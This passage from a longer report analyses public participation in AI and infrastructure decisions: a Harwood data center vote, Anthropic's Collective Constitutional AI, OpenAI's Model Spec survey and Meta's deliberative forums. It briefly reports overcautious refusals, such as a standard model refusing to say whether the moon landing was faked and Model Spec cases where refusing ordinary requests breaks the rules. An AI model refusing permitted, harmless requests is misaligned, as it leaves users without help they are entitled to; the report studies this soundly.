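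A fair comparison would also have to account for why officials negotiate. If they seek agreements mainly where opposition is strong, towns with agreements could vote against data centers more often than towns without them, even if every agreement increased support.

### Harwood

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo. Residents voted 325 to 105 against stricter rules for approving large industrial projects, and several headlines reported this as a vote for data centers. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, explains that the measure would have required these projects to go through an independent technical review, publish more information and hold at least one public hearing before the city could approve them.

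The industry's one win was therefore a vote against giving residents more of a say. The vote did not decide whether to accept a particular data center, since the measure would not have affected the one Applied Digital was already building. The city council had cleared the way for that project in September 2025 by rezoning 320 acres of farmland. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, also objected to treating the result as a simple referendum on data centers.

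Some voters may have rejected the measure because they trusted the council to judge future projects, and others because they feared driving away employers. Some may have seen little point in new rules once construction was under way. The debate over openness continued during construction, as KFGO's *Proposed Harwood charter amendment looking to make industrial negotiations more transparent* (2026) shows. Voices of Harwood, the group supporting the measure, blamed its defeat on a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026), so at least some supporters did not think the vote had settled the matter fairly.

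### Secrecy or the data center itself

The industry's defenders argue that developers lost in November because they had worked in secret and approached residents too late. On this view, the votes are evidence against bad engagement rather than against giving people a voice. The day after the election, the lawyers Malito, Ronda and Forman (2026) wrote in *Community Benefits Agreements Can Build Trust in Data Center Projects* that "trust and transparency" keep coming up in their talks with people across the industry.

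Openness may matter to communities asked to host data centers. It seemed to matter to neighbors of wind farms, though their feelings about the turbines may partly explain that. In Lancaster, the anger began with an approval that residents had known nothing about. FAS also heard repeated complaints from water utilities and environmental advocates that nobody reports what each data center uses.

But secrecy can't explain all of the opposition. Officials and others told FAS that complaints used to be about specific problems, such as noise or the distance to homes, but had widened within the past year into blanket opposition unrelated to any one project. Monterey Park's ban applies to every future developer, including those who would have been open. Learning about a data center earlier won't reassure people who expect it to raise their electricity bills. Bad experiences with secretive companies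 may have led people to distrust the whole industry, including developers who are now honest with them.

Surveys so far show more about how many people object than about what would change their minds. Seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centers in their communities, according to Public Citizen's *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, and *Most Americans Do Not Want a Data Center in Their Area* (Balu, 2026) also reports majority opposition. A more useful survey would describe the same data center to everyone and randomly vary the terms, as Parkins and colleagues did with wind farms. Some people would read that officials had negotiated in secret, and others that residents had helped choose the site. The survey could separately vary whether the developer had promised to accept an enforceable noise limit or to pay for its own power lines. If openness raised acceptance only when the promises were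 also good, the industry's explanation would be at most partly right.

OpenAI has pledged not to use confidentiality agreements in its data center deals, according to a headline listed by Marketplace's *Can communities and data centers find common ground?* (2026). This may soon make it possible to test whether secrecy was the main problem. If it was, OpenAI's next sites should meet less resistance than similar projects whose developers still ask officials to keep quiet.

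## How Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public about model behavior

Unless a law applies, the company that makes a chatbot decides how it should behave. Users who dislike its answers can complain or switch to another product, but they can't deny it a permit, as a town sometimes can with a data center. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each asked about 1,000 people to help decide how their models should behave.

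### Written rules

Both companies write down how their models should behave and use the text in training. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. In 2023 it was a list of short principles, some of which drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic applied them with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model writes two answers to the same request, reads one of the principles and picks the answer that fits it better. Training on many such choices makes the model more likely to give answers that fit the principles.

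Other methods rely on paid workers who choose the better of two answers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles more easily than the workers' choices. A list also makes public input easier to use, because a company can replace the list and retrain the model.

OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, first published in May 2024. It contains instructions, each with a level of authority, and examples of good and bad answers. Users can override a default, such as the one against swearing, by asking the model to talk like a pirate, but they can't override the rule against helping someone build a bomb.

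The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the company trains its models to follow its principles, but that the models in use don't yet fully reflect them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats this and adds that the text usually describes behavior up to three months ahead. Someone who persuades OpenAI to change the Model Spec therefore changes the company's goal, but the models' behavior may change later, or not quite as intended.

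### 1,002 Americans and 275 statements

Anthropic ran its exercise in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in decisions about technology. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* explains that a small number of developers set the values of AI models, with little opportunity for the public to weigh in. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* calls public input crucial because generative AI will shape how people work and communicate. Both are normative reasons for consulting the public, and they would hold even if doing so did not increase acceptance.

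*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools didn't track it. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter made the answers more useful but excluded the people least familiar with the technology, who may still have to deal with a chatbot when they call their bank.

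Anthropic invited members of the public to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (*Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Participants used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own, unless fewer were available. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

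The researchers then removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant, and rewrote others to make them usable, which left 275. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a new principle can't give a model a way to contact the police. This meant that participants could influence only what Anthropic's training method could change. Many people would want a say in whether a chatbot should report crimes, but the exercise excluded that question.

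Participants voted on each other's statements but could not discuss them. They also saw no examples of how a model might behave under a given principle, which Huang and colleagues list as something they could improve.

### A formula for consensus

The researchers ranked statements by *group-aware consensus*, a score that is high only when every group of voters tends to agree with the statement. A simple count of votes would let a large group outvote a smaller one on everything.

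Polis first sorts people by how they voted. It places participants who voted alike close together on a map and then divides the map into clusters. In this exercise it found two, with 708 and 386 people. (These add up to 1,094, more than the 1,002 participants reported elsewhere in the paper.) For each statement *s*, the score multiplies together the estimated chance that a random member of each group agrees:

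consensus(*s*) = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

With more groups, the formula has one factor for each. The score ranges from 0, when at least one group has no one who agrees, to 1, when everyone in every group agrees.

Suppose group A has 700 people and group B has 300, and they vote on two invented statements.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Consensus score |
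|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should admit when it is unsure | 602 (86%) | 258 (86%) | 86.0% | 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 |
| The AI should never discuss religion | 686 (98%) | 180 (60%) | 86.6% | 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.59 |

The statement about religion gets slightly more votes overall, but it scores much lower because four in ten members of the smaller group don't agree with it. The lowest qualifying score in the real exercise was 0.723, so only the statement about being unsure would have become a principle. If two groups agree equally with a statement, each needs about 85% agreement to reach 0.723.

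The researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They did this to keep the two documents comparable and to reduce the risk that training would fail. The cutoff was therefore not based on a view about how much agreement is enough. If Anthropic's constitution had been half as long, the researchers might have left out statements that scored 0.75.

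*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", which is a fair criticism as far as small minorities are concerned. The formula gives some protection against majority rule, but only to people who vote differently from everyone else on many statements, because Polis can't otherwise identify them as a group. Suppose 50 members of a small religion are spread across both groups and all reject the statement about being unsure. They could all be among the 140 people who didn't agree with it, and it would still pass.

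Huang and colleagues were encouraged by how much people agreed. They measured how evenly people split on each statement, and the median result corresponds to a gap of 75 percentage points, such as 80% in favor and 5% against. They suggest that public participation in AI could "transcend partisan divides". But statements this broad are easy to agree with. Two people can both want an AI to be unbiased and still disagree about what counts as an unbiased answer on gun control. The researchers acknowledge this, and that the constitution doesn't explain what the model should do when two principles conflict.

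### A public model and a standard one

The researchers merged statements that made the same point and reworded the rest as instructions for comparing answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the concepts in the resulting public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities. It also focused more than Anthropic's did on what a model should do rather than what it should avoid.

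To see whether this made a difference, the researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the other training data and the number of training steps.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
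| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The two ratings use the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. Paid raters chose which of two models' answers they preferred. A 22-point lead means raters would choose the model trained on Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. That difference was barely statistically significant, and the difference in helpfulness was not significant.

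The models also answered some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. The public model also declined to take a position on political opinion questions more often than the standard model did. Both behaviors fit a constitution that emphasizes objectivity.

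So public input can change how a model behaves without making it noticeably less capable. It's less certain that the public's views caused each difference between the models. The researchers merged repeated ideas in the public constitution but left Anthropic's as it was, with the word "harmless" appearing six times. That repetition could explain the standard model's small lead in harmlessness. The researchers also trained only one model on each constitution, so they couldn't tell how much two models trained on the same constitution would have differed. They had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles.

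### What reached Claude

The public model was an experiment, and Anthropic did not release it as a product. But in March 2024, Anthropic reported in its Claude 3 model card that it had added a principle from this exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The choice was reasonable, since the public model's bias scores had improved more on disability than in other categories. However, Anthropic made it without letting participants vote on which of their principles Claude should follow.

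In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution, which explains the reasons behind the behavior it wants. Anthropic said it had sought feedback on the text from earlier Claude models and from outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy and psychology. It didn't describe a public vote like the one in 2023.

The new format would make such a vote harder to repeat. People can agree or disagree with "Choose the response that is most friendly" in a few seconds, but not with several pages on how to weigh honesty against kindness. Cutting those pages into short statements would lose the reasoning that Anthropic wrote them to convey. Another exercise would probably have to ask people about particular answers instead, as OpenAI did.

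### Grants and pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI began by funding outside teams to design and test ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. In May 2023 it announced "Democratic Inputs to AI", a program of ten grants of $100,000 each. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The teams that won grants tried methods including online votes and video discussions.

The teams had plenty of freedom to choose their questions but no influence over ChatGPT. OpenAI had said at the start that it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for the time being. In January 2024 it published what the teams had learned and announced that it would form its own Collective Alignment group to collect public input and build it into its models.

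At least one team measured public support for the guidelines it wrote. Andrew Konya and his colleagues used online dialogues with Americans to draft guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice and two other topics, and 75% to 81% of the public supported the results. No company had adopted these drafts, and the figure doesn't measure whether people who disliked them would have accepted them anyway.

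OpenAI then ran its own pilot studies with about 1,000 people. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), these studies informed some of the changes in the February 2025 edition.

### Ranking four answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later, larger study. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language.

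OpenAI showed participants between 5 and 20 requests on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer, with four possible responses to each. Three of the responses were meant to cover a realistic range of opinions, and the fourth came from OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Participants ranked the responses and explained their choices, without being asked to read the Model Spec. They also scored criteria that OpenAI had written for judging responses, and added their own.

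OpenAI's exercise avoided the vagueness of Anthropic's because people reacted to particular answers rather than to words like "respectful". But participants had less control over the agenda, since OpenAI chose the requests and most of the range of responses, while Anthropic's participants could propose almost any principle.

To compare people's rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the document. OpenAI calls this the Model Spec Ranker. On average, people agreed with it about 80% of the time.

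OpenAI calls these judgments pairwise preferences, which suggests that it compared responses two at a time. Four responses make six pairs. If a participant ranks them A, B, C, D and the ranker's order is B, A, C, D, they agree on five of the six pairs, or 83%. Agreement of 80% is well above chance but less impressive than it sounds, because two people who ranked at random would agree on half of the pairs on average.

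OpenAI points out a more serious problem with the ranker. GPT-5 Thinking had already learned about human preferences in training, and this probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the document. OpenAI could check this by having the model rank the responses without reading the Model Spec. If it still agreed with people 78% of the time, the document would explain little of the agreement.

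Agreement also varied by topic. It was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. In the first, a model looked for patterns in the rankings, suggested changes, and tested whether they brought the ranker's choices closer to participants' choices. In the second, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed. For example, participants wanted the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

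The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review. OpenAI separated clarifications, which fit its existing principles, from changes of principle. It also warned that changes to higher-authority rules were less likely to succeed. The public was therefore least able to change the rules that users can't override.

Two outside summaries report what happened to particular proposals: OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

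| What participants wanted | Result | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content aimed at a broad audience | Adopted | This clarified an existing rule |
| More political content tailored to its audience | Declined | It could allow individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI agreed in principle, but needed more research and product work on safeguards |

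The adopted change modestly clarified the old rule, which allowed "general persuasive political content". That phrase could mean content for a general audience or content about general topics. Under the new wording, the audience must be broad, but the subject can be a particular politician or party. The content still must not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

OpenAI had a serious reason to decline tailored political content. A participant may find one persuasive message for young farmers harmless, but a campaign could send a different message to every voter in a country. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* separately prohibit individualized campaign messages for distribution, even if a person checks them first, so changing the Model Spec alone would not have been enough to allow them.

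After the first *Model Spec* came out in 2024, many users and developers had already asked OpenAI for a "grown-up mode" that would allow erotica. The October 2025 edition mentions these requests but still prohibits erotica in most contexts. The survey added evidence that people outside this vocal group wanted the same thing.

OpenAI notes that participants judged each answer in isolation and did not have to consider, for example, how erotica might affect children or emotionally dependent users. This is a good reason to be cautious about the results, but it is also a consequence of how OpenAI designed the study. A company that gives people no information about risks can always reply that they didn't consider them. Participants who had heard and discussed the arguments might have reached a different conclusion, or the same one with more authority.

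OpenAI's *Model Spec* changed on other subjects the survey had raised. The April 2025 edition covers suicide and self-harm but not indirect expressions of suicidal intent, which the October edition mentions. The October edition also has a new example in which the model should help a user criticize "conversion therapy" for gay and transgender people as unscientific, and refusing would break the rules.

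The example about conversion therapy closely matches the survey's finding on pseudoscience, so the survey probably contributed to it. The line about suicide is harder to trace to the survey, because OpenAI was also working with mental health experts that autumn. Other changes between the two editions clearly had a different origin. In April, the model was supposed to refuse outright when asked to write a roommate ad that excluded white people. By October, it was supposed to offer an ad without the exclusion, in line with a new approach to refusals that OpenAI had developed separately.

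### The Model Spec since the survey

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe four revisions of the Model Spec between the survey and late 2026.

| Date | Main changes | Credit to public input |
|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | Levels of authority, rules for AI agents | Yes, for "several other improvements" |
| October 27, 2025 | Mental health, emotional reliance on the model | None |
| December 18, 2025 | Users under 18 | None |
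| August 18, 2026 | Teenagers, false premises, the model's limits | None |

OpenAI's notes on the later revisions are short, and public feedback may have played a part without being mentioned. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had made many changes since 2024 because of feedback forms, public criticism and deliberate efforts to gather democratic input, and that it was investing in collective alignment. But the notes don't mention a new survey, and their subjects come from problems and products that OpenAI was already dealing with.

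According to the same post, anyone who works at OpenAI can propose an edit to the document, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. People outside the company can send feedback and read every edition, which OpenAI publishes, but they have no vote and no department represents them.

### Who decided, and who found out

Arnstein would have called all three exercises consultation, because the companies kept the right to decide.

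| | Anthropic's vote (2023) | OpenAI's grants (2023) | OpenAI's survey (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people could affect | The principles of an experimental model | Each team's own proposals | Parts of the Model Spec, mainly its wording |
| Who had the last word | Anthropic and its partner on the public constitution, Anthropic alone on Claude | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| How participants could learn the result | Published constitution, votes and paper | Published reports | Published post and data |
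| Did anyone measure acceptance? | No | No, though one team measured support | No |

Both companies were unusually open about their results. A participant in Anthropic's exercise could look up how people had voted on her statement. But the researchers didn't collect names, and their paper doesn't mention sending anyone the outcome, so she would have had to find it herself. OpenAI did not show its participants the changes it had drafted from their answers, and it acknowledges that it may have misread what they wanted.

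Neither project measured acceptance, which is surprising because both sets of researchers hoped to influence it. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may be happy with the results of a fair process even if they disagree with the principles it produces (the fair process effect). They also expect low polarization to reduce the risk that some groups will reject the principles. OpenAI calls greater legitimacy a key goal of its work and worries that a process with so many automated steps might not provide enough of it.

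Neither company asked participants whether they would accept rules they had opposed, or whether they thought the company had the right to set the rules. The raters who compared Anthropic's two models were workers paid to judge the answers. The closest evidence from participants is that Huang and colleagues received no complaints on a feedback form for bad experiences. That doesn't show that participants accepted the rules, since Carla, the parent who complied with the new school hours only because changing schools would cost too much, wouldn't have filled in that form either.

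To learn whether having a voice increased acceptance, Anthropic would have needed to ask the participants who voted against a principle and then saw it adopted. Asking all participants at the end of the exercise would not have been enough, because principles needed very high agreement in both groups. Most participants therefore got most of what they voted for and might have accepted the public constitution simply because they liked it.

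The participants in OpenAI's survey who wanted erotica or tailored political messages were a clearer group of losers. If they read the post, they learned that the company had noticed their view and why it had not acted on it. That explanation may have made them more willing to live with the rules, just as a company's reasons for a smoking ban affected its heaviest smokers most. It may also have annoyed people who had spent an hour ranking answers. OpenAI has their rankings and could still test this by inviting them to a follow-up survey in which half read its reasons before answering and half read them afterward.

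## Discussion forums run with Meta and other companies

Meta runs "community forums" on AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants read arguments and discuss them with other people before giving their final views, whereas OpenAI's participants ranked chatbot answers alone. The lab surveys participants before and after the forums, so it can measure whether their opinions changed. The exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI could not measure this.

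### A poll with a discussion in the middle

The forums use *deliberative polling*, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the method is meant to find out what a representative sample of the public would think if they had more time and resources to consider an issue.

Organizers first survey the sample and give everyone briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Then they answer the survey again. Ideally, a control group answers both surveys without taking part in the forum. If participants' average rating of a proposal rises by 0.5 points and the control group's rises by 0.2, only the remaining 0.3 points can be due to the forum.

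Meta's forums meet by video. An automated moderator gives each speaker up to 45 seconds, according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), and prompts people who haven't spoken. Meta lists these forums on AI:

| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 |
| October 2024 | AI agents | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
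| November 2025 | AI glasses and other wearables | India, US | 550 |
| November 2025 | AI agents, with five other companies | India, US | 503 |

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as making a purchase.

Meta chooses the topics, and participants rate a list of proposals. In 2023 the proposals covered how a chatbot should behave, such as whether it should remember past conversations or discuss offensive topics. None covered whether Meta should release a chatbot at all. In Arnstein's terms this is consultation, though participants receive far more information than in most consultations.

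### More people see AI as positive

The survey question closest to acceptance is whether AI has a positive impact on people's lives. It combines answers about everyday life, work and personal life. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published these results from three years of forums:

| Year | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
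| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% |

Positive views of AI became more common in all ten samples, by about 1 percentage point in South Africa and 12 in Turkey and India. But this question measures a general attitude to AI, which is closer to support than to acceptance. For example, someone who finds ChatGPT useful at work may still refuse to give an AI agent access to her bank account.

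The American figures also suggest that a forum can do little against a wider change in opinion. The 2025 participants were less positive after their discussions than the 2023 participants had been before theirs. The comparison is rough because these were different people and the lab attributes the 2025 figures to the wearables forum in one place and to the industry-wide forum in another.

### What the control groups add

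*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 forum. It compares participants' views with those of 1,108 people in control groups for the proposals, but not for the question about AI's positive impact. Two proposals about a chatbot's memory show why the comparison with control groups matters. The table gives the change in their average ratings on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

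| Country | Use past chats without telling users: participants | Same proposal: control group | Use past chats if users know and can delete them: participants | Same proposal: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | +0.32 | −0.25 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | +0.24 | −0.09 |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.83 | −0.16 |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | +0.52 | +0.01 |

Support for chatbots that secretly use past conversations fell among American participants, but it also fell in the American control group, who had read and discussed nothing. More than a third of the drop among American participants, and about half of the drop among German participants, would probably have happened without the forum. Some of the 4.6-point rise in positive views of AI in those two countries could also have happened without it. Alternatively, the control groups may have become more negative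 about AI that month, in which case the forum had a larger effect than the table suggests.

The forum seems to have made people more willing to let a chatbot remember their conversations if they stay in control. The difference from the control group was statistically significant everywhere except Germany. The American result is weaker evidence, though, because participants only caught up with the control group. They rose from 6.98 to 7.50, while the control group stayed at about 7.5 throughout, so they may have started lower by chance and drifted back toward the average.

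The forum's participants were compared with control groups on 36 proposals in each of four countries, and 30 of the 144 comparisons were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the forum changed some opinions. But only four of the 30 were in the United States, where chance would produce about two.

The control groups also can't fully correct for who chose to take part. The lab assigned people who had expressed interest either to the forum or to the control group. Only 39% of those invited to the forum took part, whereas 74% of the control group completed the second survey. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more open to changing their minds than people who only fill in a survey. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this doesn't correct for differences in curiosity. Their claim that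 the results apply to each country's whole population therefore seems too strong.

### Learning, trying and being heard

Participants learned about AI, heard other people's experiences and gave their opinions to a company, all within a few days. Comparing them with a control group that does nothing can show whether the forum changed their views, but not which part of it caused the change.

The 319 Americans in the wearables forum learned some AI terms. The share who could identify what "frontier AI" means rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who could define an AI hallucination rose from 38% to 55%. They learned much less about how the technology works. The share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%.

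Some participants also tried a chatbot for the first time. During the 2023 forum, the share who had ever used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points, depending on the country. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that in Turkey the next year, it rose from nearly 70% to 84%. A woman who first used ChatGPT because of the forum and found that it helped with her letters might well say afterward that AI has a positive impact on her life, whether or not she thought Meta was listening.

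The wearables forum provides some evidence that being heard does not make people more accepting of AI in general. American participants became more positive about AI, but their opposition to AI glasses that automatically determine when to record rose from 55% to 73%. Support for no rules on the use of AI glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%. If taking part simply made people more agreeable toward the company's technology, opposition to its most intrusive version should not have grown. Participants seem more likely to have formed firmer opinions, some favorable and some unfavorable.

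Part of the change in opinion came from people who had been undecided. For glasses that choose what to record but ask permission first, support rose by 4.7 percentage points and opposition by 3.5, because the share who didn't know or didn't answer fell from 15% to 4%. The average rating hardly changed. So support can rise because undecided people pick a side, even if the group as a whole is no more favorable.

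None of this tests the fair process effect, because participants took the second survey before Meta had announced what it would do and had no decision to accept or reject. Still, 87% of the Americans in the wearables forum called the event valuable, and over 90% said the platform gave everyone a chance to take part.

A few changes to the design would separate these explanations. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Organizers surveyed people before they received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day discussion. Surveying at these three points separates most of the effect of information from the effect of discussion. To isolate the effect of having a voice, Meta could promise half the groups a reply from its product teams and tell the others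 that only researchers would see their answers.

A forum with no product at stake might offer an easier check. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll about Colorado's AI law that the lab held in October 2025, with 254 participants and 340 people in control groups. If positive views of AI rose as much in such a poll as in Meta's forums, being heard by Meta would be very unlikely to explain the rise.

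The reports on the 2023 forum and the American wearables forum describe one survey before the event and one after it, but no later survey to show whether the changes in opinion lasted. Comparing forums from different years doesn't show this either, because Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab recruited new people each time. The lab planned calls with past participants to tell them what Meta had done with their input, according to its *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Those calls would have been a good time to ask whether participants still held their new opinions and whether they accepted Meta's decisions.

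### What Meta did with the results

In *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023), Meta at first said only that the principles participants favored "could then help inform our systems" and that it would publish the findings. It published them in April 2024. That month, in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) also promised another forum in more countries, which took place in October.

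An earlier forum, on bullying in Meta's virtual worlds, had the clearest effect on a product. Meta says the forum contributed directly to the addition of "mute assist", an automatic speech-detection tool that creators of public worlds can use.

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* lists three results of the company's forum on chatbots. The forum guided features that tell users about AI activity, such as notifications. It also informed Meta's approach to chatbot memory and helped a design team choose a more neutral default for AI agents. Meta gives no dates or earlier plans for these changes, so outsiders can't tell which of them it would have made anyway.

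The example of chatbot memory is not very persuasive. Meta cites an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know about it. Agreement ranged from 74% to 84% across countries after the forum, but it had ranged from 67% to 78% before. Meta could have learned much the same thing from an ordinary survey. It also had its own reasons to like the answer, because it wants to offer personalized chatbots.

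A case in which Meta gave up something it wanted after participants rejected it would be better evidence of influence. The wearables forum could eventually provide one if Meta wants to sell glasses that record without a command.

After the 2024 forum, Meta promised to disclose more about how it used the results. It has partly kept that promise on its page about the 2023 forum. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* summarizes what participants wanted, including agents that remember them and fit their region, but does not mention any product that changed. Meta says its forums often address long-term questions and that putting the results into practice can take time. That is reasonable, but it makes the promise hard to check.

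### Six companies ask about agents

The forum on AI agents in November 2025 began with Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal. Microsoft and DoorDash joined later. Outside groups, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy.

Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They were more open to the riskier uses if agents protected their privacy or had to get approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing.

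This conditional answer is a closer measure of acceptance than answers to the question about AI's positive impact, because it concerns what people would let an agent do. The participants' approval does not extend to an agent that pays bills without asking. Neither the lab's announcement nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives percentages for this answer, so readers can't tell how many people changed their minds or how firmly they insisted on the conditions.

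The forum could increase trust in agents by leading companies to improve them, for example by adding an approval step. Organizers tend to expect broader benefits. Fishkin said the companies and the public were "building trust", and *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026), which describes a related series of Stanford forums, predicts that those forums will create legitimacy and help society move toward collaboration with AI "rather than resistance or fear". The announcement gives no figures for trust in the six companies before and after the discussions.

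It quotes executives from two of the six companies. Joelle Pineau of Cohere said the results underscored the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which the company already focused on. Rob Sherman of Meta said technology serves people better when it reflects their feedback. Neither statement commits the company to changing or dropping a feature that participants reject. The lab planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

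## Whether people who were not asked are moved

The six companies that ran the forum on AI agents hoped to build public trust, but only 503 members of the public took part. More than a billion people use AI, so an exercise with 1,000 participants includes about one user in a million. Even if the exercise raised their acceptance by five points on a ten-point scale, the average among a billion users would rise by only 0.000005 points if no one else's acceptance changed.

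This is less of a problem for a town hearing. If 100 of a town's 5,000 residents attend, 2% of the town has taken part, and many of the others know someone who went. An AI company can gain wide acceptance from consulting people only if the exercise also affects those who merely hear that others had a say. If one user in twenty heard of an exercise and became half a point more accepting, the average would rise by 0.025 points. That is still small, but it is 5,000 times what the participants' own change would add.

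Such a gain might arise because outsiders take the exercise as a sign that the company makes its rules carefully, or because they feel that someone spoke for them. It can't come from being heard, because nobody listened to them. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien report in *How minipublics can help democracy* that outsiders support a citizens' panel and its outcomes more when they see the participants as people like themselves.

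### Commenting on a constitution

Governments that write a new constitution now usually invite the public to comment on a draft, although the comments rarely change it much. In *A Fair Process Matters*, Hirschl and Hudson used two online experiments to test whether inviting comments makes people more supportive of the result. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly write a long governing document, collect opinions on it and decide on the wording themselves.

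In one experiment, people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia read a short constitution based on Iceland's 2011 draft and, three weeks later, a slightly revised version. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. One group commented on the draft. Another didn't comment, but later read that tens of thousands of people had, that staff had carefully analyzed the comments and that the drafters had considered them. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone saw the same revised text, which the researchers had not changed in response to anyone's comments.

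| Group | Support compared with the control group (scale of 1 to 10) |
|---|---|
| Commented | +0.02 |
| Read about a fair process | +0.56 |
| Did both | +0.19 |

Only the group that read about the process without commenting differed significantly from the control group. Its members also agreed more strongly that the constitution "must be upheld and respected in all circumstances", by 0.30 points on a five-point scale. Agreeing with this statement is closer to acceptance than a rating of support is.

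Reading about other people's participation moved outsiders, but taking part had no measurable effect on the participants. Perhaps those who had commented looked for their suggestions in the revised text and didn't find them. But the difference between people who only read the account and those who also commented could easily be due to chance.

The gain among outsiders is also less certain than it appears in the table. It comes from an analysis of 467 people, apparently those who spent at least ten minutes on the second survey. The account of the process was several hundred words long, so people who read it could reach ten minutes while paying less attention to the constitution than people in the control group. When Hirschl and Hudson analyzed all participants, one country at a time, the account made a difference only in Britain, and the evidence there was weak.

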